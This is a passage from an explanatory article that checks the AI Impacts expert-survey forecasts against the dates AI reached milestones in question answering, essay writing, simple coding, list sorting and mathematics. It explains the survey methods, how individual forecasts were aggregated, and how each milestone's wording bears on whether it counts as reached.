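# AI milestones reached ahead of the forecasts in the AI Impacts expert surveys

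## The three surveys and how their milestones are dated

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, machine learning researchers predict when artificial intelligence will be able to do particular things. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the survey with academic collaborators, and Katja Grace has led every round. The first three rounds took place in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a fourth, from 2024.

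In each of the first three rounds, researchers forecast when AI would reach a list of milestones, which were concrete tasks ranging from folding laundry to matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had 32 milestones, and the 2023 survey added seven. Researchers also forecast two much larger events: machines that outdo people at every task, and machines that could take over every occupation. Neither has happened, so nobody can grade those forecasts directly. Many of the milestones have been reached, which makes it possible to check how well these experts predict progress in their own field.

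### Who answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Between early May and late June 2016, 352 of them replied, a response rate of 21%. To keep the survey short, the team showed each person only a few milestones, chosen at random, so each milestone had a small group of forecasters. The computer game StarCraft 2 had 24, the fewest of any milestone, and writing a high-school history essay had 42. With so few forecasters, a difference of a year or two between two tasks, or between two surveys on the same task, may be just noise.

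The second survey ran from June to early August 2022. AI Impacts randomly assigned half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 to this survey and the rest to another team's. AI Impacts reached about 4,271 people and received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

For the third survey, in October 2023, the team widened the pool from two venues to six by adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,778 respondents from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%. Each person forecast four tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates. The wider pool seems to have changed the forecasts little. When the team compared authors from the two original conferences with everyone else, the 50% dates for nearly all tasks differed by about half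 a year or less. The largest gap was four and a half years, for a milestone about Atari video games.

It is tempting to read the three rounds as one group of experts revising its views. They are not that. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), an essay that scored the first two surveys, notes that only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. AI Impacts did give returning participants the questions they had seen before, but since each person had seen only three or four tasks, that leaves about five repeat forecasters per task on average. The people who turned out right or wrong in 2022 are, almost without exception, different people from those who turned out right or wrong in 2016. What the surveys do support is a comparison of averages across similar populations. (A 2019 survey, which Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues describe in *Forecasting AI Progress*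 (2022), did recontact some of the 2016 respondents, but it reworded too many questions for its dates to sit beside the others.)

With a response rate of 15 to 21%, the results could be biased. The team tried to limit this by paying participants, sending reminders and keeping the invitation vague about the topic, which in 2023 was described only as the future of AI progress. Some groups still replied less often. In 2023, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among a sample of non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. The shortage of industry respondents could matter for near-term forecasts, since industry labs build the largest systems. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most such traits had no significant link with the dates people gave for human-level AI, so it is less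 likely that the task dates are heavily distorted.

### What the respondents were dating

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) counts a task as feasible when one of the labs with the most resources "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to, so their forecasts don't predict when a product will go on sale and don't account for cost or demand.

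The two larger events are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL comes when "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", again "better and more cheaply than human workers". For both, respondents had to leave out work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". For HLMI but not FAOL, they also had to assume that human science continues "without major negative disruption".

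HLMI and FAOL set a far higher bar than any single milestone because they require machines to do everything better and more cheaply than human workers. A milestone usually requires a fixed level of performance on one task, and that level varies between tasks. The StarCraft 2 milestone, for example, is set at the level of the best human in the world, and the laundry milestone at that of the median clothing store employee.

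### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts asked every question about timing in one of two forms. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI, a mistake in the first survey that the team kept for consistency). AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, and in 2023 each respondent kept the same form throughout.

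Logically, both forms sample the same curve, which shows the probability a person gives to a milestone being reached by each year, but people give later dates in the fixed-years form. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form is more accurate, so they averaged over both, and the later surveys did the same.

An invented respondent shows how the averaging works. Suppose she says that a task has a 10% chance of being feasible in 3 years, a 50% chance in 10 years and a 90% chance in 24 years. These are three points on a curve, and the analysts need the whole curve. They take it from the gamma family, a standard set of curves for waiting times. Each gamma curve starts at zero today, never falls, and climbs toward 100%. Two numbers fix it: a shape, and a scale in years. The analysts choose the pair that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps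 between the curve and the stated probabilities. For this respondent a shape of 2 and a scale of 6 years come very close, and for a shape of 2 the formula is short:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/6) · e^(−t/6)

Here F(t) is the probability that the task is feasible within t years. At 3, 10 and 24 years the formula gives 9.0%, 49.6% and 90.8%, each within about one percentage point of her answers.

A second hypothetical respondent, asked in the fixed-years form, answers 15% for 10 years, 40% for 20 years and 85% for 50 years. A gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 15 years fits his answers to within two points and reaches 50% after about 25 years. The aggregate forecast is the plain average of the two respondents' curves at each date. At ten years her curve is at 50% and his is at 14%, so the aggregate is 32%. The aggregate reaches 50% after 15.4 years, which is earlier than the midpoint between the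 respondents' own 50% years of 10 and 25.

A third person might answer "never" to everything. In the 2023 data the team recorded such answers as 100 million years, which keeps that person's curve effectively at zero for the whole period of interest. The average of all three curves then reaches 50% only after about 28 years, more than twelve years later than without the third person. One person has very little effect among 250 answers, but with 24 to 50 answers per task, as in 2016, a few skeptics can move a date noticeably.

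The procedure is imprecise for tasks that respondents expect soon. The shortest horizon in the fixed-years form is ten years, so someone who thinks a lab could do the task next year and someone who thinks it will take six years can both only answer 100% for all three dates. Many gamma curves fit those answers equally well, so where the curve crosses 50% in the first decade depends on the fitting routine rather than the respondent's view. For milestones that arrived within a few years of a survey, about half of the underlying answers therefore provide little information about the exact year.

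### Two published forecasts for every task

The 2016 answers are public in two versions, and people who cite them do not always notice which one they are using. The first is the aggregate, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published for all 32 tasks. They label it the "median" because it is the midpoint of the averaged curve. The second is the median of the individual answers, which Alexander used to score the survey.

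Whether AI reached the history essay milestone early depends on which forecast is used. Alexander judged that AI had reached it in 2023. The aggregate forecast was 9.6 years, or about 2026, which makes the milestone some three years early. The median in Alexander's list was 2023, and this exact match led him to call the accuracy of the 2016 experts "mind-boggling".

| Milestone (2016 survey) | Aggregate, years from 2016 | Aggregate 50% year | Median used by Alexander |
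|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 2, from video of the screen | 6.0 | 2022 | 2020 |
| Telephone banking | 8.2 | 2024 | 2022 |
| Simple Python code | 8.2 | 2024 | 2026 |
| High-school history essay | 9.6 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Physical laws of a virtual world | 14.8 | 2031 | 2026 |
| Go, with as little practice as a human | 17.6 | 2034 | 2024.5 |
| New York Times best-seller | 33.0 | 2049 | 2046 |
| Putnam competition | 33.8 | 2050 | 2051 |
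| Publishable mathematical theorems | 43.4 | 2059 | 2066 |

The aggregate date is more than nine years later than the other version's for Go, but about seven years earlier for theorems, so no fixed adjustment can convert one version into the other. A writer who picks whichever version suits each task can make the same experts look prescient or badly wrong.

The aggregate is a better standard than the median. The surveys' own papers report it for all three rounds, and it draws on all three of each person's answers. It also distinguishes between tasks that have the same median. In Alexander's list, 15 of the 32 medians for 2016 fall on 2026, ten years out, which looks more like a preference for round numbers than fifteen equal forecasts. The aggregates for those fifteen tasks range from 7.8 to 14.8 years. But the aggregate is more affected by the long tail of skeptics, and where that makes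 it later than the median, it also makes AI progress look more surprising. So the median should appear beside the aggregate wherever the choice between them changes whether a milestone counts as early.

### Dating the event itself

Comparing a forecast with the outcome requires dating the milestone, which Alexander, who relied on a small group of judges, called "hard and subjective". The least subjective rule is to date a milestone by the first public demonstration that meets its full wording. The milestone's lead or lag is the number of years by which that demonstration came before or after the 50% year. A gap of less than a year is too small to count as early or late, because the forecasts are yearly figures with wide spreads.

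The full wording of each milestone matters because the short labels in charts and articles tend to drop or change its conditions. Alexander's list has AI folding laundry "as well as the best humans", but the survey milestone is to fold it as well and as fast as the median store employee. Programs have beaten the best Go players since 2016, but the milestone limits the program to as many practice games as a top player has played. AI Impacts put that limit at about 50,000 games, the number that the champion Lee Sedol had probably played, compared with perhaps a hundred million for AlphaGo. The telephone banking milestone requires that the system annoy customers no more than human operators do, which a benchmark of correct answers can't measure.

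Three verdicts follow from the rule:

- **Reached:** someone has publicly shown a system that meets every condition in the wording.
- **Disputed:** a public demonstration exists, but it leaves some condition unmet or untested, or informed people disagree about whether it qualifies.
- **Not reached:** there is no public demonstration with a serious claim to meet the wording.

These verdicts are based on when a task was demonstrated, but respondents forecast when it would become feasible, which can be earlier. Suppose a lab begins work on a task in January and shows a finished system in September. The survey counts a task as feasible if a well-funded lab could do it in under a year, so this one was feasible in January at the latest. The gap can be much longer if no lab takes up the task. For example, a company able to beat the best players of the mobile game Angry Birds may never see a reason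 to try.

A task therefore became feasible no later than the date it was demonstrated, so leads measured from that date are, if anything, too short, and lags too long. A task listed as "not reached" may also be feasible already if nobody with enough money has tried to demonstrate it, which is more plausible for a video game than for a skill with commercial value.

In 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts repeated all of the 2016 tasks, including any that AI could already do. For instance, Alexander's judges agreed that the program Pluribus had met the poker milestone in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 put it in 2027. In such cases, the part of the lead that falls before the survey reflects what respondents did not know, or did not accept, about the AI of their own day. Only the years after the survey can count as an error about the future.

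## Answering questions, writing essays and simple code

Six of the milestones require answers, an essay or a short program, the kind of output that large language models produce. In 2016, respondents expected AI to reach all six between about 2022 and 2026.

| Task | 2016 aggregate (median) | 2022 median | 2023 aggregate | System and date | Verdict against the 2016 aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
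| Factoid questions, using the web | 2023 (2021) | 2026–27 | by 2028 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Reached, about on time |
| Open-ended factual questions, using the web | 2026 (2026) | 2027 | by 2028 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Reached, about 3 years early |
| Questions without a settled answer | 2026 (2026) | 2032 | by 2028 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Reached, 3.5 years early |
| High-grade history essay | 2026 (2023) | 2025 | by 2028 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Reached, nearly 3 years early |
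| Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 (2026) | 2025 | about 2025 | Code models, 2021 | Reached, about 3 years early |
| Learning to sort long lists | 2022 (2021) | 2027 | by 2033 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Disputed |

The medians are Alexander's, and the 2016 ones seem to cover only about half of the respondents. For all six tasks, the 2016 medians match the figures in Levermore (2023), in which a researcher at Rethink Priorities scored the 2016 survey using only the answers in the fixed-probabilities form.

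The 2023 column mostly gives limits because Grace and colleagues plotted these aggregates on a chart without printing the years. The chart is in date order, and five of the six tasks come before fine-tuning a language model, which had at least an even chance of being achieved by 2028. Sorting comes later, but within ten years of the survey.

### Three kinds of question

The survey's sample factoid questions are about the poisonous substance in oleander plants and the number of lizard species in Great Britain. A system has to use the internet to answer any such "easily Googleable" question better than an expert who also has internet access. The same conditions apply to the open-ended questions, such as why the lights dim when someone turns on a microwave, or when home insurance covers a new roof.

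Alexander's judges credited both tasks to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, less than four months after the second survey closed. Levermore also counted both as done by February 2023. ChatGPT could answer a wide range of such questions in clear prose, but it did not meet the full wording. At launch it could not search the web, and when its training did not cover a question, it often made up a plausible fact or source. An expert with a search engine rarely gets an easily Googleable factoid wrong, so there is very little room to do better.

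Exam results from a few months later also suggest that "better than an expert" was an overstatement. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional fields. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, scored 44% on it. According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, while expert-level performance, the 95th percentile of human test takers in each subject, is 89.8%. Those questions are harder than the survey's factoids, so the result isn't conclusive. But GPT-4 scored slightly below the experts, and the survey's expert can also look things up.

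A strict reader would date success to February 2023 at the earliest, when Microsoft combined an OpenAI model with web search in its Bing chatbot, or later if invented facts still disqualify a system. For factoids, the 2016 aggregate of 7.2 years points to August 2023. ChatGPT and Bing both arrived less than a year before that, which is too close to count as early. If the answers only became reliable enough after August 2024, the task was late. It was about a year and a half late by the 2016 median in any case.

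The aggregate forecast for answering open-ended questions was 9.8 years, or early 2026, so this milestone came early if a system released before 2025 counts as meeting it.

The task on questions without a settled answer is less demanding. The system must give "good answers in natural language", but it doesn't have to outperform an expert or use search. One example is whether the thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, is extinct. A good answer gives the accepted view, mentions the reported sightings and explains how much weight they deserve. ChatGPT could do this when it was released in November 2022. It might invent a sighting in a particular answer, but the task only requires good answers in general, so the release date is a fairly safe date for this milestone.

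That was three and a half years ahead of the 2016 aggregate and much further ahead of the 2022 median of 2032, which respondents gave only months before ChatGPT came out. They expected this task to take the longest of the six.

The 2016 respondents had not ruled out such early dates. In Levermore's figures, the median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI could answer the open-ended questions within five years, and a 10% chance that it could answer the unsettled ones within four. ChatGPT was released six and a half years after the survey, later than both of those dates.

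### The history essay

The essay is for a high-school history class and answers a question such as how whaling affected the industrial revolution. It must be one that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors".

The required grade is harder to achieve than a pass from a plagiarism detector. Plagiarism detectors look for passages copied from existing texts, and a language model mostly composes new sentences, so it usually passes. The survey team does not seem to have had in mind software that tries to recognize AI writing, since Grace and colleagues' short name for the task refers to "unique" essays written "without plagiarizing".

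In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the aggregate forecast for the essay was 9.6 years, or about January 2026. Respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities gave medians of 2 years for a 10% chance, 7 years for 50% and 15 years for 90%, or 2018, 2023 and 2031. In the summer of 2022, the median year for a 50% chance was 2025. In October 2023, respondents expected only one of the 39 tasks, writing simple Python code, to be achieved sooner than the essay, so the aggregate forecast for the essay fell between about 2025 and 2028.

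ChatGPT was the first serious candidate for the milestone, but opinions differed on whether it qualified. In its first few months, one high-school teacher gave two of its history essays below-average grades of 9 out of 20 or lower. In February 2023, Levermore marked the milestone as not reached. GPT-4 was released on March 14. Alexander dates the milestone to 2023. Planned Obsolescence credits ChatGPT and GPT-4 with reaching it within months of the 2022 survey, and adds that GPT-4 "does pretty well in college classes too".

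March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, is the best single date, because the doubts about ChatGPT concerned the quality of its essays and GPT-4 was clearly a stronger writer. The evidence is limited, however. A better test would have teachers grade a large batch of essays without knowing which ones a machine wrote.

| Forecast | Even chance by | Lead if GPT-4 was first | Lead if ChatGPT was first |
|---|---|---|---|
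| 2016 aggregate | January 2026 | 2.8 years | 3.1 years |
| 2016 median | mid-2023 | 0.2 years | 0.5 years |
| 2022 median | 2025 | about 2 years | about 2.5 years |

Whether the essay milestone counts as early depends on which forecast is used, and hardly at all on which system is chosen. It was early by the aggregate forecast but on time by the 2016 median. That median is based on only about twenty answers, if the two forms of the question went to roughly equal numbers of the 42 forecasters.

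The essay milestone could be dated later because GPT-4 still made up some sources, and a teacher who checked every quotation and reference would mark an essay down for that. A strict reader might therefore count the milestone as met only once a system could look up real sources and cite them correctly. If such a system existed by the end of 2024, the milestone was still reached at least a year ahead of the aggregate forecast.

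The 2023 forecast is harder to excuse than the two earlier ones, because GPT-4 had already been public for seven months. Respondents still thought AI would not have an even chance of writing the essay until 2025 or later.

### Python code for simple algorithms

This milestone asks for "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" that implements simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way to sort a list by repeatedly splitting it around a chosen value. The system has to write the program, and being able to sort a list is not enough. (Larger jobs, such as building a whole website, are separate milestones.)

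Alexander dates the achievement to 2021. That year OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model with extra training on public code, which could write short Python functions from a plain description. The aggregate forecast of 8.2 years pointed to August 2024, so a 2021 date is about three years ahead of it and about five years ahead of the 2016 median of 2026.

Invented facts are less of a problem here, because anyone can run the code to see whether it works. However, the survey question specifies a system "given only" a specification of a sorted list and several examples of lists going through quicksort. Codex was trained on a huge number of public programs, and quicksort is one of the most common textbook examples. If "given only" also applies to training, Codex had far more help than the question allowed and may have reproduced code it had already seen.

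The wording of the other milestones suggests that the restriction covers only the request. Milestones that limit training do so explicitly. The Go task limits the number of games a program may train on, and one of the Atari tasks allows 20 minutes of training play. The StarCraft task has the system play "given a video of the screen", which is most naturally read as a limit on what it sees during a match. If "given" means the same in the Python task, the 2021 date stands. On a stricter reading, the system would have to work out quicksort from the examples without ever having seen the code, which Codex was not shown to do.

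### The claim about 2027

Sources disagree about when AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to be able to write simple Python. A popular claim is that they did not expect it until about 2027. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which Benjamin Todd first published in March 2025 as *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, cites this as evidence that researchers have been too pessimistic, and adds that the 2023 respondents moved the date up to 2025. Alexander, however, gives 2025 as the forecast from the 2022 survey.

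Todd's and Alexander's figures are compatible because they are different statistics. Todd's comes from Grace and colleagues' chart comparing the 2022 and 2023 aggregates, which combine both forms of the question. Alexander's is a median of individual answers. If he calculated it as he did for 2016, it leaves out everyone who got the fixed-years form.

Suppose, in a hypothetical 2022 survey, that people with the fixed-probabilities form give a median answer of three years, or 2025, and that their averaged curve reaches 65% by year five. People with the fixed-years form give lower probabilities, and their averaged curve reaches 35% by year five. If the groups are equal in size, the combined curve reaches 50% in year five, so the aggregate forecast is 2027, two years later than the first group's median.

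The paper doesn't state the 2022 figure for Python, but it can be roughly checked against a chart that ranks tasks by how far their forecasts fell between the two surveys. Python is among the few that fell most, which is consistent with a drop from 2027 to 2025, twice the average drop of one year. Another chart in the paper shows only the 2023 forecasts, with Python at about 2025, so a reader who looks for 2027 there may wrongly conclude that Todd misread the survey.

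The 2027 figure is correct, but the usual wording overstates it. An aggregate forecast of 2027 means that respondents saw an even chance of success by then. It does not mean they believed AI could not do it sooner. They were also answering the full question, and some may have taken "given only" strictly.

It is also unclear whether researchers had become more pessimistic since 2016, because the aggregate forecast moved later, from 2024 to about 2027, while the median moved slightly earlier, from 2026 to 2025. The 2022 respondents still placed the task in the future by both measures, a year after Codex appeared, and they did the same with at least one other task that AI had already completed.

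80,000 Hours is more cautious than Alexander about the date of the achievement. It says AI could "maybe" meet the condition in 2023 and "definitely by 2024", but it doesn't explain why the models of 2021 fall short. If 2024 were right, the 2016 aggregate forecast would have been almost exactly correct.

### Sorting long lists

Learning to sort long lists differs from the Python task. The system must learn to sort efficiently, and then handle lists much longer than any it trained on, without anyone giving it the form of the solution.

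The survey makes a comparison with the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that learned to add and could then add much longer numbers than those it had trained on. As of 2016, sorting had been harder. The Neural Turing Machine had not learned to sort. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter had, but its designers trained it on step-by-step records of a sorting program at work, which revealed much of the method.

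The aggregate forecast of 6.2 years gave a date of August 2022. Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT with reaching the milestone, which would make the forecast accurate to within a few months. Levermore also counted the milestone as reached.

The case that ChatGPT met this milestone is weak, though. Its training text included many explanations of sorting and many sorting programs, which gave it the form of the solution. If writing a sorting program were enough, Codex would have qualified in 2021, and this milestone would add almost nothing to the Python one. If the model has to sort the numbers itself, it is likely to drop or repeat some when the list is very long.

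Another candidate is a type of program in which a trained model estimates where each number belongs in the sorted list and ordinary code corrects the result. Such programs can sort a billion numbers faster than standard routines, but people designed the method, and the model performs only one step of it.

Respondents seem to have treated the two tasks as different. In October 2023 they expected simple Python before any of the other 38 tasks, while sorting came 23rd, behind StarCraft and telephone banking. If most had thought that writing a sorting program was enough, the two dates should have been close together. None of these systems clearly meets the stricter test, so the sorting milestone is disputed. It may have been feasible for years, since the task is small and a leading lab would gain little from demonstrating it.

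## Mathematics, from the Putnam competition to unsolved problems

In 2016, respondents expected AI to take longer to master research mathematics than any other task on the list, and they expected the Putnam competition to take a long time too. About ten years later, AI was doing both at a high level, so the gaps between forecast and outcome are largest in mathematics.

| Task | 2016 aggregate (median) | 2022 median | 2023 aggregate | Strongest first candidate | Verdict |
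|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 2050 (2051) | 2027 | 2028–2033 | AxiomProver, December 2025 | Reached, 24 years early |
| Solving a long-standing open problem | – | – | 2050 | OpenAI's models, October 2026 | Reached, 24 years early |
| Routinely proving publishable theorems | 2059 (2066) | 2037 | 2045 | OpenAI's models, October 2026 | Disputed; 33 years early if it counts |

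The medians are Alexander's. Leads are against the 2016 aggregate, except for the open problem, which only the 2023 survey included.

Other figures from Grace and colleagues give a rough idea of the missing 2022 aggregates. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for the Putnam task moved earlier by more than the date for simple Python code, which moved by about two years. In 2023 the Putnam task ranked 30th of 39 and was still forecast within ten years, so its 2022 aggregate was probably in the early or middle 2030s. For theorems, the wait given by people who answered in the fixed-probabilities form differed by only 0.08 years between the two surveys, with a margin of about seven years either way, so the 2022 aggregate was probably not far from 2045.

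The biggest change came before that, between 2016 and 2022, when the median date moved 24 years earlier for the Putnam and 29 years earlier for theorems. Over the same period, the typical task in Alexander's list moved three years later. The 2016 medians may come from only about 22 and 15 answers, so part of the change could be noise. Still, researchers seem to have started changing their minds about mathematics before ChatGPT came out.

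### The Putnam competition

In the Putnam competition, undergraduates in the United States and Canada have six hours, in two sessions, to write proofs for 12 problems worth ten points each. Most entrants get very few points. To reach the milestone, a system has to do as well as the best entrants.

AI first came near this level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a second system for geometry solved four of the problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. But people translated the problems for them into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems also took up to three days on a single problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

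A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35, enough for gold. Their language models read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the contest's time limits. Neither model solved the sixth problem, so both still scored below the few students who solved all six.

AI systems first outscored the top student on a Putnam exam in late 2025. In November, the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, compared with 90 for the best student. That paper had been online for almost a year, so its solutions might have been in the model's training data. The 2025 paper, which students sat on December 6, avoids this problem. AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom Math, solved eight of the 12 problems by the end of the exam and the other four over the next few days, and Lean checked the proofs.

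December 2025 is therefore the best date for this milestone, since nobody can beat a full set of correct solutions to new problems. Its weak point is the extra time, because human entrants have a time limit even though the survey's wording sets none, and eight solved problems are worth only 80 points. Applying the six-hour limit would require a later demonstration. Even if that took until the end of 2026, the lead over the 2016 aggregate forecast would fall only from 24 years to 23.

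The median respondent in 2022 did much better. That forecast of 2027 was only about a year and a half too late.

### A long-standing problem, without further help

To reach the open-problem milestone, a system given a list of long-standing unsolved problems must "solve one without more input from humans". The survey's main example of such a list is the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

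The most famous proof of 2026, that of the Riemann hypothesis, fits this wording poorly. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how far the count of prime numbers can stray from the standard estimate. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes Alpöge's original statement that he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model.

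There is no serious doubt that the proof is correct. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted every step. Two of those checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false argument.

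But Alpöge contributed a great deal of human input. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report in which the journalist Konstantin Kakaes describes months of repeated, expert-guided work.

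Anthropic had tried something closer to the survey's conditions that August, when its staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. After that, according to Scientific American, they did little more than tell it to "believe in itself" and "keep going". Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, and had 60 other copies of itself do the checking. It proved a new theorem about the zeros but did not solve the problem.

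OpenAI's October 6 release of hundreds of new results is much better evidence for the milestone. Aaronson (2026) gives the count as 372 in *The Mathocalypse*, Kakaes as 377, and Williams (2026) as 706 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Kakaes says that most of the results each came from a single prompt, so people gave the system no further help after stating the problem.

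One of these results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. For many optimization problems, finding the best solution is too slow, so programmers settle for an approximation. The conjecture implies that for a family of such problems, improving even slightly on one standard approximation method is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP. OpenAI released a Lean certificate with the proof.

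Kakaes writes that most of the several hundred results came from a single prompt, so this particular proof may have needed more. But the milestone requires only one success from a list, even if the system fails on everything else, and at least one of the long-standing problems solved very likely qualifies. If so, the milestone was reached by October 2026, 24 years ahead of the 2023 aggregate forecast.

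There are several earlier candidates:

- In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a question from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart.
- In July, Alpöge used the model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician suggested the problem, and that Alpöge thanked the model for working during the World Cup final. That suggests Alpöge left it largely alone, but does not prove it.
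- In September, OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

The extent of human help is more clearly documented for the October results than for these. The lead over the forecast is between 24 and 24.5 years whichever of the four dates is used.

### Publishable theorems

The task that respondents in 2016 expected to take longest requires a system to routinely and autonomously prove theorems that are "publishable in top mathematics journals today". The system must also generate the theorems it proves.

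The 2026 results easily meet the first condition, since they include answers to some of the best-known questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science. However, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, complained in messages that Aaronson posted on *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026) that the paper was impossible to read without AI help and that many of its citations were irrelevant. A journal might well send it back for rewriting, but the milestone concerns theorems, and top journals would have wanted a proof of this one from anybody. The word "today" also fixes the standard at the date of the survey, so the milestone doesn't change if journals raise their standards because AI has made such theorems easier to prove.

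"Routinely" was a reasonable doubt until October. After that, important results came out every few weeks, and then every few days:

- On October 26, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, a committee of five outside experts, accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), but said that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. It settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.
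- In early November, Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reported a proof of a 2009 conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and wrote that open problems were "dropping like flies".
- On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.
- In papers dated December 4, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). The model constructed spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. Lean has checked the main result.

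The VP ≠ VNP proofs are especially good evidence, because two companies reached the same theorem on the same day with different bounds. The theorem concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers. It looks much like the determinant of linear algebra, which is easy to compute. Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n grid with a size polynomial in n. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the circuit needs a size of at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)), and OpenAI's shows at least about exp((log n)^(5/4)). A polynomial such as n^c equals exp(c · log n), so both bounds eventually outgrow every polynomial because they raise log n to a power greater than 1. They are still far below the size of the best known circuits,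 which is around 2^n.

People outside the companies cannot easily tell how often the systems fail, because a list of proofs leaves out failed attempts. By December 2026, though, the systems were succeeding regularly, which is the more natural meaning of "routinely". A low success rate would matter if the word meant that most attempts should work, but mathematicians also fail at most of the hard problems they try.

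The October results also meet the "autonomously" requirement, at least for the step from problem to proof. Most needed one prompt, and a system that can do this hundreds of times does not depend on an expert steering it for months.

Most of the famous results answer questions that people had posed years earlier, so the systems did not have to decide what was worth proving. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one of the partial exceptions, which concerns the fastest way to multiply two n × n grids of numbers. The number of steps grows roughly as n^ω, and researchers had tried to find ω since the late 1960s. The school method gives 3, and Volker Strassen lowered that to about 2.81. Many experts were confident that the true value was 2. In October an OpenAI system proved that ω is at most 9/4, and in November OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4. People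 had asked for the value of ω, but they had not supplied this theorem to be proved.

Claude's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is another exception. It produced a theorem that Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of the original request. A person had chosen the area, but Claude generated the theorem, recognized that it was worth reporting and proved it. Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

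These cases show that a system can find a new statement while working toward a goal, but not that one can regularly choose its own questions and turn them into theorems that a top journal would publish. Whether the milestone has been reached is therefore disputed. It may already be feasible without having been demonstrated, because labs seeking publicity have a strong reason to aim at famous problems and little reason to show that a model can invent good new ones.

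If the October release counts, the milestone came 33 years ahead of the 2016 aggregate, 19 years ahead of the 2023 aggregate and more than ten years ahead of the 2022 median. Even if no system met the last condition until 2030, it would still have come almost 30 years ahead of the 2016 aggregate.

No other task on the 2016 list is likely to match that lead. Every task except the Putnam, proving theorems and writing a bestselling novel had an aggregate forecast of less than 18 years, so none of the others could be reached 30 years early. The leads in mathematics are large partly because respondents expected those milestones to take so long.

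### Why respondents put mathematics so late

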